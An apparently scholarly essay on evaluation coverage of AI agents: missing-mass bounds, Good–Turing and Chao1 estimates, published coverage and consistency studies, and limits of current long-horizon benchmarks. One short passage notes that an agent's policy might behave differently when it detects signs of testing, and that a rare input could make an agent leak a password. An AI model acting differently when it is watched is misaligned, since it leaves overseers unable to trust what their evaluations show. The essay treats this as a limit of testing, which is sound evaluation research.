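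The method of summarising is part of the agent's policy. Li and colleagues changed the model that wrote the summaries while keeping the model that carried out the task fixed. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, the success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Some of that 13-task difference could be due to chance. They also note that a summary can affect later actions, for example by omitting a file path or a command that has already failed.

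An agent may solve as many tasks with a shortened history as with a full one and still follow a different policy. Across ten families of text-based household and science tasks, Chittepu and colleagues found that the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with their compact records than with the full history (95% confidence interval: −1.8 to 5.3). They deliberately did not require the agent to take the same actions with both. *AMBER* sets a stricter goal, which is for an agent with a shortened history to act approximately as it would with the full one. *RECAP* (2026) trains a model with a compressed context towards a similar goal, using the same model with its full context as the teacher.

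Runs with a full history are weak evidence of what the agent will do from a summary, unless there is evidence that it acts alike in both cases. In Li and colleagues' comparison of summarising models, agents made only about one summary per run on average. Shorter tests might never trigger a summary, which would leave the agent's policy unobserved at every decision point that follows one.

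## How much of an environment can a fixed number of runs reach?

N runs of H decisions each can visit at most NH distinct decision points. For example, twenty runs of 50 decisions can visit at most 1,000, and they reach that limit only if no decision point comes up twice. Real runs usually visit far fewer.

One reason is that runs of the same task often start from the same place. If all twenty do, the limit drops only slightly, to 981, but runs that start together also tend to stay together for a while, because few situations can follow from the first few decisions. Runs also return to places they have already been, which adds nothing to V if the policy is stationary. (A full history can never recur within a run, although two runs can share one.)

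The agent's habits reduce V further. An agent that prefers one route through a building will take it in most runs, however many other routes there are. If a deterministic agent has a fixed start in a fully predictable environment, all twenty runs are identical and visit at most 50 decision points.

### States behind a sequence of choices

Some states are hard to reach because the agent must first make several right choices in a row. Suppose a lock has ten steps. At each step, one of four actions takes the agent to the next step, and the other three send it to a dead end it cannot leave. An agent that acts at random gets through the lock with probability (1/4)^10, or about once in a million attempts.

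This environment has only ten steps, a dead end and an exit. Out of 1,000 random runs, about 250 will get past the first step, 16 past the third and one past the fifth. Reaching one step further takes about four times as many runs, so adding a step to the lock adds only one state but quadruples the number of runs needed to reach the end.

Researchers use locks like this to test how well learning algorithms explore. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one with ten actions and 100 steps, in which random actions earn the best reward with probability 10^−100. In *PC-PG* (2020), the agent's first action takes it into one of two locks. Each correct move then brings a small penalty, while falling into the dead end brings none, so an agent that learns from rewards has an incentive to enter the dead end early. One agent that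 received a bonus for exploring succeeded about half the time, by exploring one lock to the end. An observer of such an agent would not learn what it does at the end of the other lock.

As a task gets longer, a fixed number of runs may never reach the last part of it, even when the agent is good at each step. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time gets through a ten-step lock in 35% of runs, a 50-step lock in 0.5%, and a 100-step lock in about one run in 38,000. An agent that never makes a mistake reaches the end every time, but its runs don't show how it would act after a mistake.

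### Coverage weighted by visits

Count coverage, V/D, weights every decision point equally, including ones the agent almost never meets. An observer who wants to predict the agent's next run may care more about visit-weighted coverage, the probability that a decision point in a new run already appeared in the observed runs. The new run must have the same agent, tasks and starting conditions. The missing mass is one minus this coverage, the probability that the decision point is new.

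The two kinds of coverage can be very different. Suppose ten of 1,000 states receive 99% of visits, divided equally. The other 990 share the remaining 1%, so each receives about one visit in 99,000. A sample of 100 independent draws from this distribution will almost certainly include all ten common states and will include, on average, one rare state.

| Draws | Average number of states seen | Count coverage | Visit-weighted coverage |
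|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.1% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 99.1% |
| 100,000 | 639 | 64% | 99.6% |

After 100 draws, the observer knows what a deterministic agent will do in about 99% of its future decisions. But with four actions available in each of the 989 unvisited states, about 10^595 stationary policies still fit the observed behaviour.

A missing mass of 1% is less reassuring when runs are long. If each decision independently had a 1% chance of being in an unseen state, 63% of runs with 100 decisions and 95% of runs with 300 would include at least one such state.

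### How large the missing mass can be

To calculate the expected missing mass, take a state that each draw visits with probability p. N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and if they do, it adds p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum over all states of

p(1 − p)^N.

A very rare state adds little because p is small. A common state also adds little, because N draws are almost certain to include it. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, show that a state adds most when p is 1/(N + 1), so that N draws would visit it about once on average. Even then it adds less than 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. With S states, the expected missing mass is therefore at most

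S/(eN).

For 1,000 states and 100,000 draws, the bound is 0.368%. The expected missing mass in the example above is 0.364%, close to the bound, because 100,000 draws visit each rare state about once on average.

The bound holds however the agent distributes its visits, but it exceeds 100%, and so is useless, when N is less than S/e. When N is at most S, Berend and Kontorovich give a better bound of e^(−N/S). For 1,000 states and 100 draws this is 90%, and the missing mass would be almost that high for an agent that visited all 1,000 states equally often. So 100 draws could leave a missing mass of 90% or, as in the example, only 1%, depending on how concentrated the visits are.

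Both bounds get weaker as the environment grows. For the agent with over a million possible observation histories in a 20-decision task, S/(eN) stays above 100% until there are more than 385,000 draws. With infinitely many states, the expected missing mass still falls towards zero, but it can fall arbitrarily slowly.

So far the draws have been independent, but consecutive states in a run are not, because the agent's current state affects its next one. Rajaraman and colleagues handle this by considering each step number separately. If the runs are independent, the states at step seven of N runs, for example, are N independent draws from the distribution of states at that step. Averaged over all the steps, the expected missing mass is at most 4S/(9N).

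Their bound doesn't depend on the run length, H. Longer runs provide more data, but they also add steps at which the agent might act differently. With 100 states, 1,000 runs guarantee an expected missing mass of at most 4.4%, whether each run has ten decisions or 500. With ten runs, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### Estimating what the runs have missed

An observer usually doesn't know how likely each state is, but can estimate the missing mass from the draws alone. Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If f1 is the number of states that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

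f1/N.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the estimate as a series of small tests, one for each draw. Each test sets a draw aside and checks whether its state appears among the others. If it doesn't, that draw would have been a discovery. The discoveries are exactly the draws whose states appeared only once, so f1/N is their share of all draws.

In the 1,000-state example, 100 draws contain one rare state on average, so the average estimate is about 1%, which is correct. But about 37% of samples contain no rare states, and the estimate is then almost always zero.

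*STADS* (2018) applies the same estimate to fuzzing, a way of testing software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. Testers can use it to estimate the probability that the next input will produce a kind of behaviour they haven't seen, without knowing how many kinds there are.

Estimating the number of unseen states is harder. Anne Chao proposed a method in 1984, now called Chao1, that also uses f2, the number of states that appear exactly twice. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation. Suppose all states are equally likely, and the number of visits to each follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The number of states visited once is then about λ times the number never visited, f0, and the number visited twice is about λ/2 times the number visited once. Eliminating λ gives

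f0 ≈ f1^2 / (2 × f2).

Adding this to the number of states seen gives the Chao1 estimate of the total. The estimate is generally a lower bound, because some states may be too rare to affect the counts. Schmitz and Rahmann found that methods based on species seen once tended to underestimate the total when some species were much rarer than others and the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population.

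The estimate can be badly wrong, as the 1,000-state example shows. A typical sample of 100 draws has one state that appears once and none that appear twice. The formula would then divide by zero, so *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* gives a version for this case, roughly f1(f1 − 1)/2. With f1 equal to one, this version estimates no unseen states. An observer relying on it would conclude that the environment has 11 states and that the runs had visited them all.

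With 10,000 draws, about 90 states appear once and between four and five appear twice. The estimate is then about 895 unseen states, which is almost exactly right. It is this accurate only because all the rare states in the example are equally rare.

### Why dependence within runs weakens the estimates

Good–Turing and Chao1 both assume independent draws. Pananjady and colleagues show how this can fail in an environment that tends to stay in the same state. Suppose there are 10,000 states, and each step has a 99% chance of staying put and a 1% chance of jumping to a random state. A run of 1,000 steps visits only about 11 states, so the missing mass is about 99.9%. But the run usually spends many steps in each state, so hardly any state appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is at most 1% on average. Chao1 also relies on f1, so its estimate of the number of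 unseen states will usually be far too low as well.

To correct this, Pananjady and colleagues test whether a step would have been a discovery by removing it along with its neighbours in the run and checking whether its state appears anywhere else. The window of removed steps has to be longer than the mixing time, roughly the number of steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. In the example, this is between 50 and 200 steps. Their guarantee is for a single long run that can keep moving among all the states, but in many agent tasks a run may pass through a stage once and never return.

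Another option is to count whole runs. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study observations that can each contain many features, such as a trap that catches several species. If each run is an observation and each state a feature, we can estimate how many new states the next run will contain by dividing the number of states that appear in exactly one run by the number of runs. For example, if 60 states each appear in only one of 20 runs, the next run should contain about three new ones.

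This approach needs the runs to be independent, but the steps within a run can be related. A state that one run occupies for 100 steps now counts as reached by only one run. However, the error bounds that Ayed and colleagues prove assume that features occur independently, which is rarely true of states in the same run. One unusual run can reach a group of new states together, so with few runs the estimate may be far off.

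### Measured coverage of a file manager

Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026), in *StateCraft*, measured coverage in an environment whose full contents they knew. They were training a model to simulate the screen of a file manager, the program for browsing folders on a computer, and needed many recordings of one in use. An automated data collector with no task to complete made the recordings by repeatedly choosing something on the screen that it could interact with, such as a folder or a menu. The results therefore do not describe an AI agent under evaluation.

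The coverage measurement used 60 sessions, each with its own randomly generated set of folders. In each session, the collector made twenty runs of 300 actions, or 6,000 in total. It visited 9.6% of the folders on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points between sessions. If each folder were a single decision point with the same number of available actions, a deterministic agent that visited the same folders would leave about 90% of its policy unobserved.

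Coverage fell with depth, from 63% of folders at the first level to about 1% at the seventh. As with the lock, reaching a particular folder at the seventh level means opening the right folder at each level above it. Only 58.6% of runs in the main training data reached the third level, and 18.3% reached the fifth.

How the collector chose its actions made a large difference to how far it got. Venturoli and colleagues also ran a program that mostly clicked at random points on the screen. A third of its 24 runs reached the third level and none reached the fifth. They estimate that the chance of a random click moving the program forward falls from 34% in the home folder to 1.8% at the fifth level. The random program also lacked the main collector's procedure for recovering when it got stuck, which may explain part of the difference.

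A separate estimate seems to contradict the 9.6% figure. The 1,956 runs in the main training data took 586,210 actions and visited 5,615 distinct states, counting dialog boxes as well as folders. They visited 890 of these states once and 530 twice. From these counts, the Chao1 estimator gives about 747 unseen states and a total of about 6,362, so the runs would have covered 88.2%.

The two percentages have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all the folders in a session, including those the collector had little chance of finding. The 88.2% is a share of the states that Chao1 estimates this collector would eventually visit if it continued in the same way. Since Chao1 tends to underestimate the total, the true share is probably lower. Venturoli and colleagues warn that visits in the same run are not independent, which limits what the estimate can show, and that the estimate does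 not establish coverage of every reachable state.

The same data give some idea of visit-weighted coverage, which neither percentage measures. A run of 300 actions visited 37.1 distinct states on average. The runs overlapped heavily, as all 1,956 together visited only 5,615 distinct states, compared with over 72,000 if none had overlapped. The entropy of the visits, which measures how evenly they were spread, was 6.70 bits, about the same as if they had been divided equally among 104 states.

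Dividing the 890 states visited once by the number of actions gives a Good–Turing estimate of about 0.15% for the missing mass. This is probably too low, because more than half of the actions left the state unchanged. Counting by runs avoids this problem. At least 890 states appeared in only one of the 1,956 runs, so the next run should reach at least 0.46 new states on average.

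## What share of decision points do evaluations of long-horizon agents visit?

The exact share is unknown because there is no agreed list of decision points to divide by. Venturoli and colleagues could give a percentage for their file manager because they knew how many folders it contained. An agent on an ordinary computer can open a web page, write a program or type any text into any box, and nobody has listed all the situations that could follow.

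In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) measure how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. They treat the agent's policy as history-dependent. An exact calculation would have to cover too many possible histories and would need probabilities that an outside observer cannot see, so they train a neural network on sampled runs to approximate it.

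To calculate a share, an observer has to replace histories with something countable, such as the pages of a website or the tools an agent can use. As with the grid, the percentage depends heavily on what the observer chooses to count.

Major evaluations of long-horizon agents do not appear to report what share of decision points they visit. They usually report success rates, or figures based on them. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, gives the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. For OSWorld 2.0, a set of professional tasks on a desktop computer, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports the percentage of tasks an agent completes and an average score that includes partial credit. As with the three-room agent, very different policies can earn the same score.

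### Pages of a website

*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a real website a set of test tasks uses. Its program, also called GTA, writes tasks for web-browsing agents. The program first maps a site by following links, with each page as a node. The paper's measure, page coverage, is the share of first-level nodes that the tasks use. These nodes correspond roughly to the site's functions, such as product details or the checkout. Page coverage is adapted from line coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of software tests runs.

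Tasks from three earlier datasets covered 11.0% (WebDS), 20.2% (AgentTrek) and 24.3% (NNetNav) of pages. GTA's tasks covered 77.4% to 80.7%.

Much of this gap probably comes from how each dataset obtains its tasks. AgentTrek turns online tutorials into tasks, while NNetNav lets a language model explore a site and then labels what it did as a task. Huang and colleagues argue that a model exploring freely keeps to obvious routes, such as opening one product page after another, and overlooks things like sales and rewards programmes. That may explain NNetNav's low coverage, but not that of WebDS, which had the lowest coverage and does not generate its tasks automatically. GTA picks a page from its map, finds related pages, and asks a language model to write a question that needs information from two of them, so it can use pages that an exploring model would rarely open.

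The comparison has several weaknesses. Huang and colleagues measured each earlier dataset on only one website: WebDS on the mattress company Casper's, AgentTrek on ESPN's, and NNetNav on Under Armour's. The differences between the three may therefore reflect the sites. Larger sets of tasks will also tend to reach more pages. GTA produced 5,000 single-site tasks for more than 50 websites, an average of fewer than 100 per site.

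The measure also leaves out everything below the first level. If coverage of a website falls with depth as steeply as it did in the file manager, first-level coverage will greatly overstate the share of all pages that the tasks use.

Page coverage describes the tasks, and an agent may visit different pages when it attempts them. Each GTA task comes with a short path of pages that leads to the answer, but an agent may fail to find that path or take another.

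A page can also contain many decision points. Suppose a site has 100 first-level pages, each linked to all the others, and 100 tasks that visit two pages each. If the tasks reach 80 different pages, page coverage is 80%. But if the agent's choice on a page can depend on which page it came from, there are 9,900 combinations of current and previous page. The tasks cover at most 100 of these, or about 1%.

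Higher page coverage may also make tasks less realistic. Human judges rated the realism of 20 tasks from each of three datasets on a scale from one to three. GTA's tasks scored 1.53, compared with 1.68 for WebDS and 1.98 for AgentTrek. Huang and colleagues suggest that working from a map of the site can produce questions that users would not naturally ask. Such tasks raise count coverage because they reach neglected pages, but they add less to visit-weighted coverage if an agent in ordinary use would seldom visit those pages.

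### Coverage scores for agent tests

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures for tests that check whether an agent has got worse after developers change its model or instructions.

Three of them are shares of a known total:

- Tool coverage is the share of the agent's available tools that it used at least once.
- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme inputs, such as the smallest and largest values a tool accepts, that the agent tried.
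- Model coverage is the share of language models the developer intends to support that the tests included.

These totals are small compared with the number of decision points. An agent that uses three of its ten tools in tests has tool coverage of 30%, and calling each of the other seven once raises that to 100%. Bhardwaj notes that one trivial call counts as much as many calls with varied inputs. Model coverage spans several policies rather than one, because changing an agent's language model generally changes its policy.

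Path coverage is the number of distinct sequences of actions and tools in the runs, divided by an estimate of the number possible. If the developer programmed the agent's workflow as an explicit graph, a tester can count the paths through it up to some maximum length. Otherwise, Bhardwaj estimates the total with Chao1, the estimator that Venturoli and colleagues used for their file manager.

With this estimate, discovering a new path can lower the reported coverage. Suppose ten runs follow four paths, one of them six times, another twice, and the other two once each. Chao1 gives a total of 4 + 2^2/(2 × 1) = 6 paths, so coverage is 67%. If an eleventh run follows a new path, the estimated total rises to 5 + 3^2/(2 × 1) = 9.5 and coverage falls to 53%. Coverage falls even though the tests have covered more paths, because the new path is evidence that more remain unseen. Bhardwaj acknowledges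 that the measure can fall temporarily.

State coverage is harder still, because Bhardwaj considers an agent's full state space to be infinite. The method first replaces detailed states with a limited set of simplified ones. If the tests visit k distinct simplified states, the score is

1 − exp(−k/λ).

Here λ is the number of distinct simplified states the tester expects for that type of agent, based on experience. The score rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 100%.

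| Distinct states visited | Score if λ = 50 | Score if λ = 100 | Score if λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 86% | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 78% |

The formula does not include the number of possible states, so the percentage it gives is not a share of all the states. With λ = 100, tests that visited all of 60 simplified states would score 45%, while tests that visited 300 out of a million would score 95%. Testers can use the score to compare two sets of tests, as long as they simplify the states in the same way and keep λ the same. The set that visits more distinct states will score higher, so a plain count would give the same ranking.

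Bhardwaj combines the five measures by taking their geometric mean, so a zero on any measure makes the combined score zero. This may help a developer find a neglected part of a test plan. The score does not measure V/D, because it mixes shares of three different lists with an estimate and a rescaled count.

### Ten runs of the same task

Running the same task again is the simplest way to collect more behaviour, but an agent may do much the same thing each time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents, each based on a different model, ten times on each of 200 questions (8,000 runs). The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require information from more than one text. The agents could search for documents, retrieve one, or give a final answer.

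| Model | Steps per run | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.4 | 3.2 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.2 | 73.7% |

Ten runs of the Claude agent contain about 51 decisions. If the actions so far identify a decision point, 2.3 distinct sequences of about five steps contain at most about 12 distinct decision points, and fewer if the sequences begin the same way. The Llama agent's ten runs contain about 47 decisions at no more than about 20 distinct points. So most decisions in these runs occur at points already visited and don't raise V.

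Variation depends on how the developer sets up the model. At first, Gemini produced the same action sequence in more than 99% of runs, even though Mehta had set the temperature to 0.7, which should allow random choices. Its behaviour varied more only after Mehta changed another sampling setting. In a smaller test at temperature 0, with five runs of each of 20 questions, Claude and Gemini followed one sequence per question, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3.

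In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied agents with a wider choice of tools. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or finding an email, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Three of the GPT models had the lowest average, 1.6 distinct sequences of tools per task, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, 3.3.

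These sequences include only the names of the tools. Two runs that search the inbox and then send an email count as the same, whatever they search for or write. Yagubyan also compared what the agents entered into the tools. On a scale from zero to one, the average similarity between pairs of runs was 0.87 for their sequences of tools and 0.69 for their inputs. After two runs make the same search in different words, their contexts differ, so they are at different decision points even if they go on to use the same tools.

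Ten runs can therefore count as only two or three distinct runs if an observer counts tools, but as nearly ten if the observer counts full contexts. Counting full contexts raises V, but it raises D by much more.

### Where runs part, and how length matters

Runs that diverge early can visit more distinct decision points than runs that diverge near the end. Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences between runs occurred within the first two steps. But even the tasks that Yagubyan classified as hard took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge.

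Mehta's results vary more between models. Runs of the Llama agent had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5 and 18.8% for all four models together. Mehta's description of the differences as concentrated at the second step fits Llama much better than the other models.

Behaviour varied more on questions that took more steps. Mehta found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the average number of steps on a question and the number of distinct sequences for all the models together, with individual models ranging from 0.50 for GPT-5 to 0.74 for Llama. This would be expected if every step gives the runs another chance to diverge. Difficulty could also explain it, since an unsure agent may both take longer and try different approaches. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its questions took only about five steps on average.

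Mehta also ran the four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where runs are much longer. Claude averaged 53.3 steps, about five times as many as GPT-5's 10.5, but the length of its runs varied less in proportion to their average. So a model that takes more steps is not necessarily less predictable than one that takes fewer. (This part of the study measured variation in the number of steps, and did not count distinct sequences.)

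Both studies are small, and newer models have come out since. More consistent models might repeat the same behaviour across runs even more often, and extra runs of the same task would then reveal even less about the rest of the policy.

### What a capable agent's runs leave out

In both studies, agents varied least on the tasks they did well. Mehta's models answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they followed at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they followed at least four. This is partly because easy questions lead to both consistent behaviour and correct answers. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the relationship was still statistically significant for three of the four models, but not for Claude.

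Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, give more direct evidence about the states that agents visit. They trained small language models to play two grid games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole). Models that first learned to describe the current state and predict the next one usually became better players than models that learned only from rewards. For one model, this first step raised the success rate from 25.6% to 59.8% in Sokoban and from 22.1% to 70.9% in FrozenLake.

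The stronger agents visited fewer distinct states than the weaker ones, 25 compared with 40 in Sokoban and 23 compared with 32 in FrozenLake. Chen and colleagues also report the share of these states that appeared in at least one successful run, and the last two columns below are calculated from those shares.

| Game | Agent | States visited | On a successful run | Only on failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
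| Sokoban | weaker | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Sokoban | stronger | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| FrozenLake | weaker | 32 | 9 | 23 |
| FrozenLake | stronger | 23 | 18 | 5 |

The stronger agents visited more of the states that lead to success and far fewer of the others. That is good play, but it shows an observer less of the policy. If these agents had deterministic stationary policies with four possible moves in each state, visiting 15 fewer states in Sokoban would leave about a billion times as many compatible policies, and visiting nine fewer in FrozenLake would leave 262,144 times as many. These ratios do not depend on the total number of states, as long as both agents face the same boards.

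People who study a capable agent may look only at its successful runs, for example to copy its methods. In Sokoban, those runs would show how the stronger agent acts in 12 of the 25 states it visited. The other 13 appeared only in failed runs, which could show how it plays when things go wrong. The weaker agent visited more states, 40 in all, but its successes would reveal even less of its policy because only five of those states were on a successful run.

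It is unclear how far this result extends to larger agents. The models Chen and colleagues trained had at most three billion parameters, the grids were small, and most results come from a single training run. Their stronger agents passed through fewer states than the weaker ones, but their action sequences were more varied. In Mehta's study, by contrast, the two most accurate models had the fewest distinct sequences. A capable agent may therefore use several good routes or keep to one, but either way it will spend little time in states that good play avoids.

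### An upper bound for current evaluations

N runs of a task can visit at most NH decision points, so an evaluation can visit at most NH times the number of tasks.

METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR (2026), 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR makes six independent runs of each task, which would be 1,368 runs for the full collection, though it puts an evaluation at about 1,000.

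METR mentions "many steps" in describing the process but gives no number. Human working time is a poor guide to it because, according to METR, agents usually take fewer actions than people and often write a program in one attempt. For most of the tasks, 1,000 steps per run is probably an overestimate. At that length, 1,368 runs would contain about 1.4 million decisions.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours. Most of the tasks involve at least two applications or services. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 steps per run, compared with fewer than 30 in the original version. At 250 steps per run, running every task once would involve 27,000 decisions.

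The number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task. The agents in *LongHorizon-Harness*, for example, can type commands as well as click on the screen, and one command can replace a long series of clicks. On the 50 SWE-bench tasks in Mehta's study, the averages ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini, so five Gemini runs of each task contain about 20,000 decisions.

To get a denominator for coverage, suppose that a short checklist describes everything about a task that the agent can respond to. Each item is true or false, such as whether the agent has edited a certain file or whether a certain test passes. Ten items give 1,024 states, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. The table shows the highest possible count coverage for each task, assuming that every combination can occur and that no run returns to a state that it or another run has visited.

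| Evaluation | Runs per task | Steps per run | Decisions per task | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 6 | 1,000 (assumed) | 6,000 | 100% | 0.6% | 0.0006% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | 1 (assumed) | 250 | 250 | 24% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
| SWE-bench, Gemini 3 Pro (Mehta) | 5 | 82 | 409 | 40% | 0.04% | 0.00004% |

Six long runs could in principle visit every state when the checklist has ten items, but the same runs would miss more than 99% of the states when it has 20. Even if the agent had only two actions in each state, the number of deterministic policies that fit those six runs would then have more than 313,000 digits.

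It is hard to say which checklist is most realistic. Many combinations of items may be impossible, just as most arrangements of noughts and crosses on a board can't occur in a game, and removing them would raise the percentages. But 20 yes-or-no items are very few for describing a desktop with a browser, several documents and a file system. An agent that responds to its whole history has far more decision points than any of these checklists allow.

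The runs will also visit fewer decision points than the upper bound, because they overlap and return to earlier states, as they did in the file manager. Each METR task gets six runs, whether it would take a person a few minutes or more than eight hours, so if longer tasks have more decision points, six runs will usually cover a smaller share of them.

Six runs may be enough for METR, which estimates success rates by combining results from many tasks. Learning most of an agent's policy would take far more. With 20 items and runs of 250 steps, visiting every state would take at least 4,195 runs of each task, even if no state were visited twice. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so these runs would cost at least about $21,000 per task.

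## When do unvisited decision points matter?

Many compatible policies are a problem only if they differ in ways that matter to the observer. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, about 10^595 policies fit 100 draws, but all of them make the same choice in about 99% of the agent's future decisions. An observer who used one of these policies, picked at random, to predict the agent would rarely be wrong.

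Identifying a policy is therefore much harder than predicting its ordinary behaviour, because identification requires 100% count coverage, while prediction requires only high visit-weighted coverage.

### Why the size of the set may not matter

For many purposes, prediction is enough. Someone who hires out a delivery robot wants to know how often parcels arrive, and can estimate this from a sample of deliveries. With 100 independent runs and a true success rate of 90%, the measured rate will usually be within six percentage points of the true one, however many states the environment has.

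Some compatible policies may also never produce different behaviour in practice. The two policies compatible with the three-room agent's behaviour differ only in the cellar, so if the agent never goes there, it doesn't matter which is correct.

This reasoning is sound if future runs resemble the observed ones, no rare situation is very harmful, and there are not too many future runs. Often at least one of these conditions fails.

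### When use differs from testing

Visit-weighted coverage describes new runs from the same source as the old ones. The office robot's runs visited 100 states, all with the office empty. Suppose those states account for 99% of its decisions when it works alone. If its owner then lets it work during office hours, and people are present for half of its decisions, coverage falls from 99% to 49.5%, even though the robot and the set of compatible policies have not changed.

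Other people can also change which situations occur. If one input in a million makes an agent reveal a password, random testing will almost never find that input, but an attacker who discovers it can use it repeatedly. A policy can also respond to signs that someone is testing the agent. In that case, no test has visited the decision points where those signs are absent.

Even if nothing changes between testing and use, a rare situation can outweigh all the others. Suppose an agent earns $1 in an ordinary run, but one run in 1,000 reaches a situation in which its choice costs $10,000. It loses about $9 per run on average. An observer who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing that situation and seeing the agent earn $1 every time.

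### Rare situations in a million runs

If a situation occurs in one run in 1,000, the probability that 100 independent test runs all miss it is 0.999^100 = 0.905, or about 90%. If people then run the agent a million times under the same conditions, they will encounter the situation about 1,000 times.

A deterministic agent that reaches the same decision point 1,000 times will make the same choice each time. One unvisited decision point can therefore lead to 1,000 failures or none, and tests that missed it provide no direct evidence about which.

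Situations that are individually rare can be common as a group. Suppose there are 500 of them, each occurring independently with probability 0.001 per run. A hundred runs will miss about 452 of them on average, and the next run will have about a 36% chance of including at least one of those.

### A hundred runs without a failure

An observer might instead count failures, without trying to work out the policy. Suppose 100 independent runs contain no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100, which is 37% for p = 1% and 13% for p = 2%. The probability falls to 5% at p = 2.95%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

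For N runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 situation | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.95% | 29,500 |
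| 1,000 | 37% | 0.30% | 2,990 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 300 |

The 3% figure is an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the agent may never fail. But 100 clean runs are only weak evidence against a failure rate of 1% or 2%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The calculation does not involve the number of states or the length of the task, so it works for environments with too many states to list. But it requires independent runs under the conditions in which the agent will be used, so 100 identical runs of a deterministic agent count as only one.

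### What unseen states can cost an imitator

Imitation learning has an exact theory of how much reward a learner can lose because of decision points it never saw. The learner studies an expert's recorded runs and then performs the task itself. Its loss is the expert's average total reward minus its own. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps can earn at most H, and the expert's choice can depend on the step number as well as the state.

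Behaviour cloning, the simplest learner, copies the expert at every recorded decision point and may do anything elsewhere. If the expert is deterministic, the deterministic policies that behaviour cloning can produce are exactly the compatible ones, so a bound on its loss also limits how much worse than the expert a compatible policy can be on average.

With N recorded runs and nothing else to go on, the expected loss from behaviour cloning is at most of order

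SH²/N,

which means that it is at most a constant multiple of this quantity. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a loss of a lower order.

The proof uses an expert whose action at each state and step is drawn at random, so its recorded choices contain no information about the others. Every compatible policy is then equally probable, and at an unseen decision point any learner picks the expert's action with probability 1/A, whatever method it uses.

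In this environment, a wrong guess loses as much reward as possible. One state is a trap, with no exit and no reward. In every other state, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a new random state, while any other action leads to the trap. One of these states is common, and each of the rest has probability 1/(N + 1), the value at which a state adds the most to the expected missing mass.

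Suppose there are ten rare states and two actions, and the learner has 999 recorded runs of 100 steps. At each step, a given rare state comes up with probability 1/1,000, and the probability that it is missing from all the records for that step is 0.999^999, or about 37%. The learner therefore meets an unseen decision point at about 0.37% of steps, and guesses wrong in half of these cases. It makes only one mistake in about 540 steps, but if it makes a mistake at step 20, it also loses the rewards from the remaining 80 steps. Its total reward averages 91.2, compared with the expert's 100.

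Doubling the run length to 200 steps raises the average loss from 8.8 to 32.9, almost four times as much. The bound contains H² because a run twice as long gives the learner about twice as many chances to make a mistake, and each mistake adds about twice as much loss.

Any compatible policy in the 100-step example would correctly predict more than 99.6% of the expert's decisions on average. But a randomly chosen compatible policy would earn about 9% less than the expert if it did the task itself.

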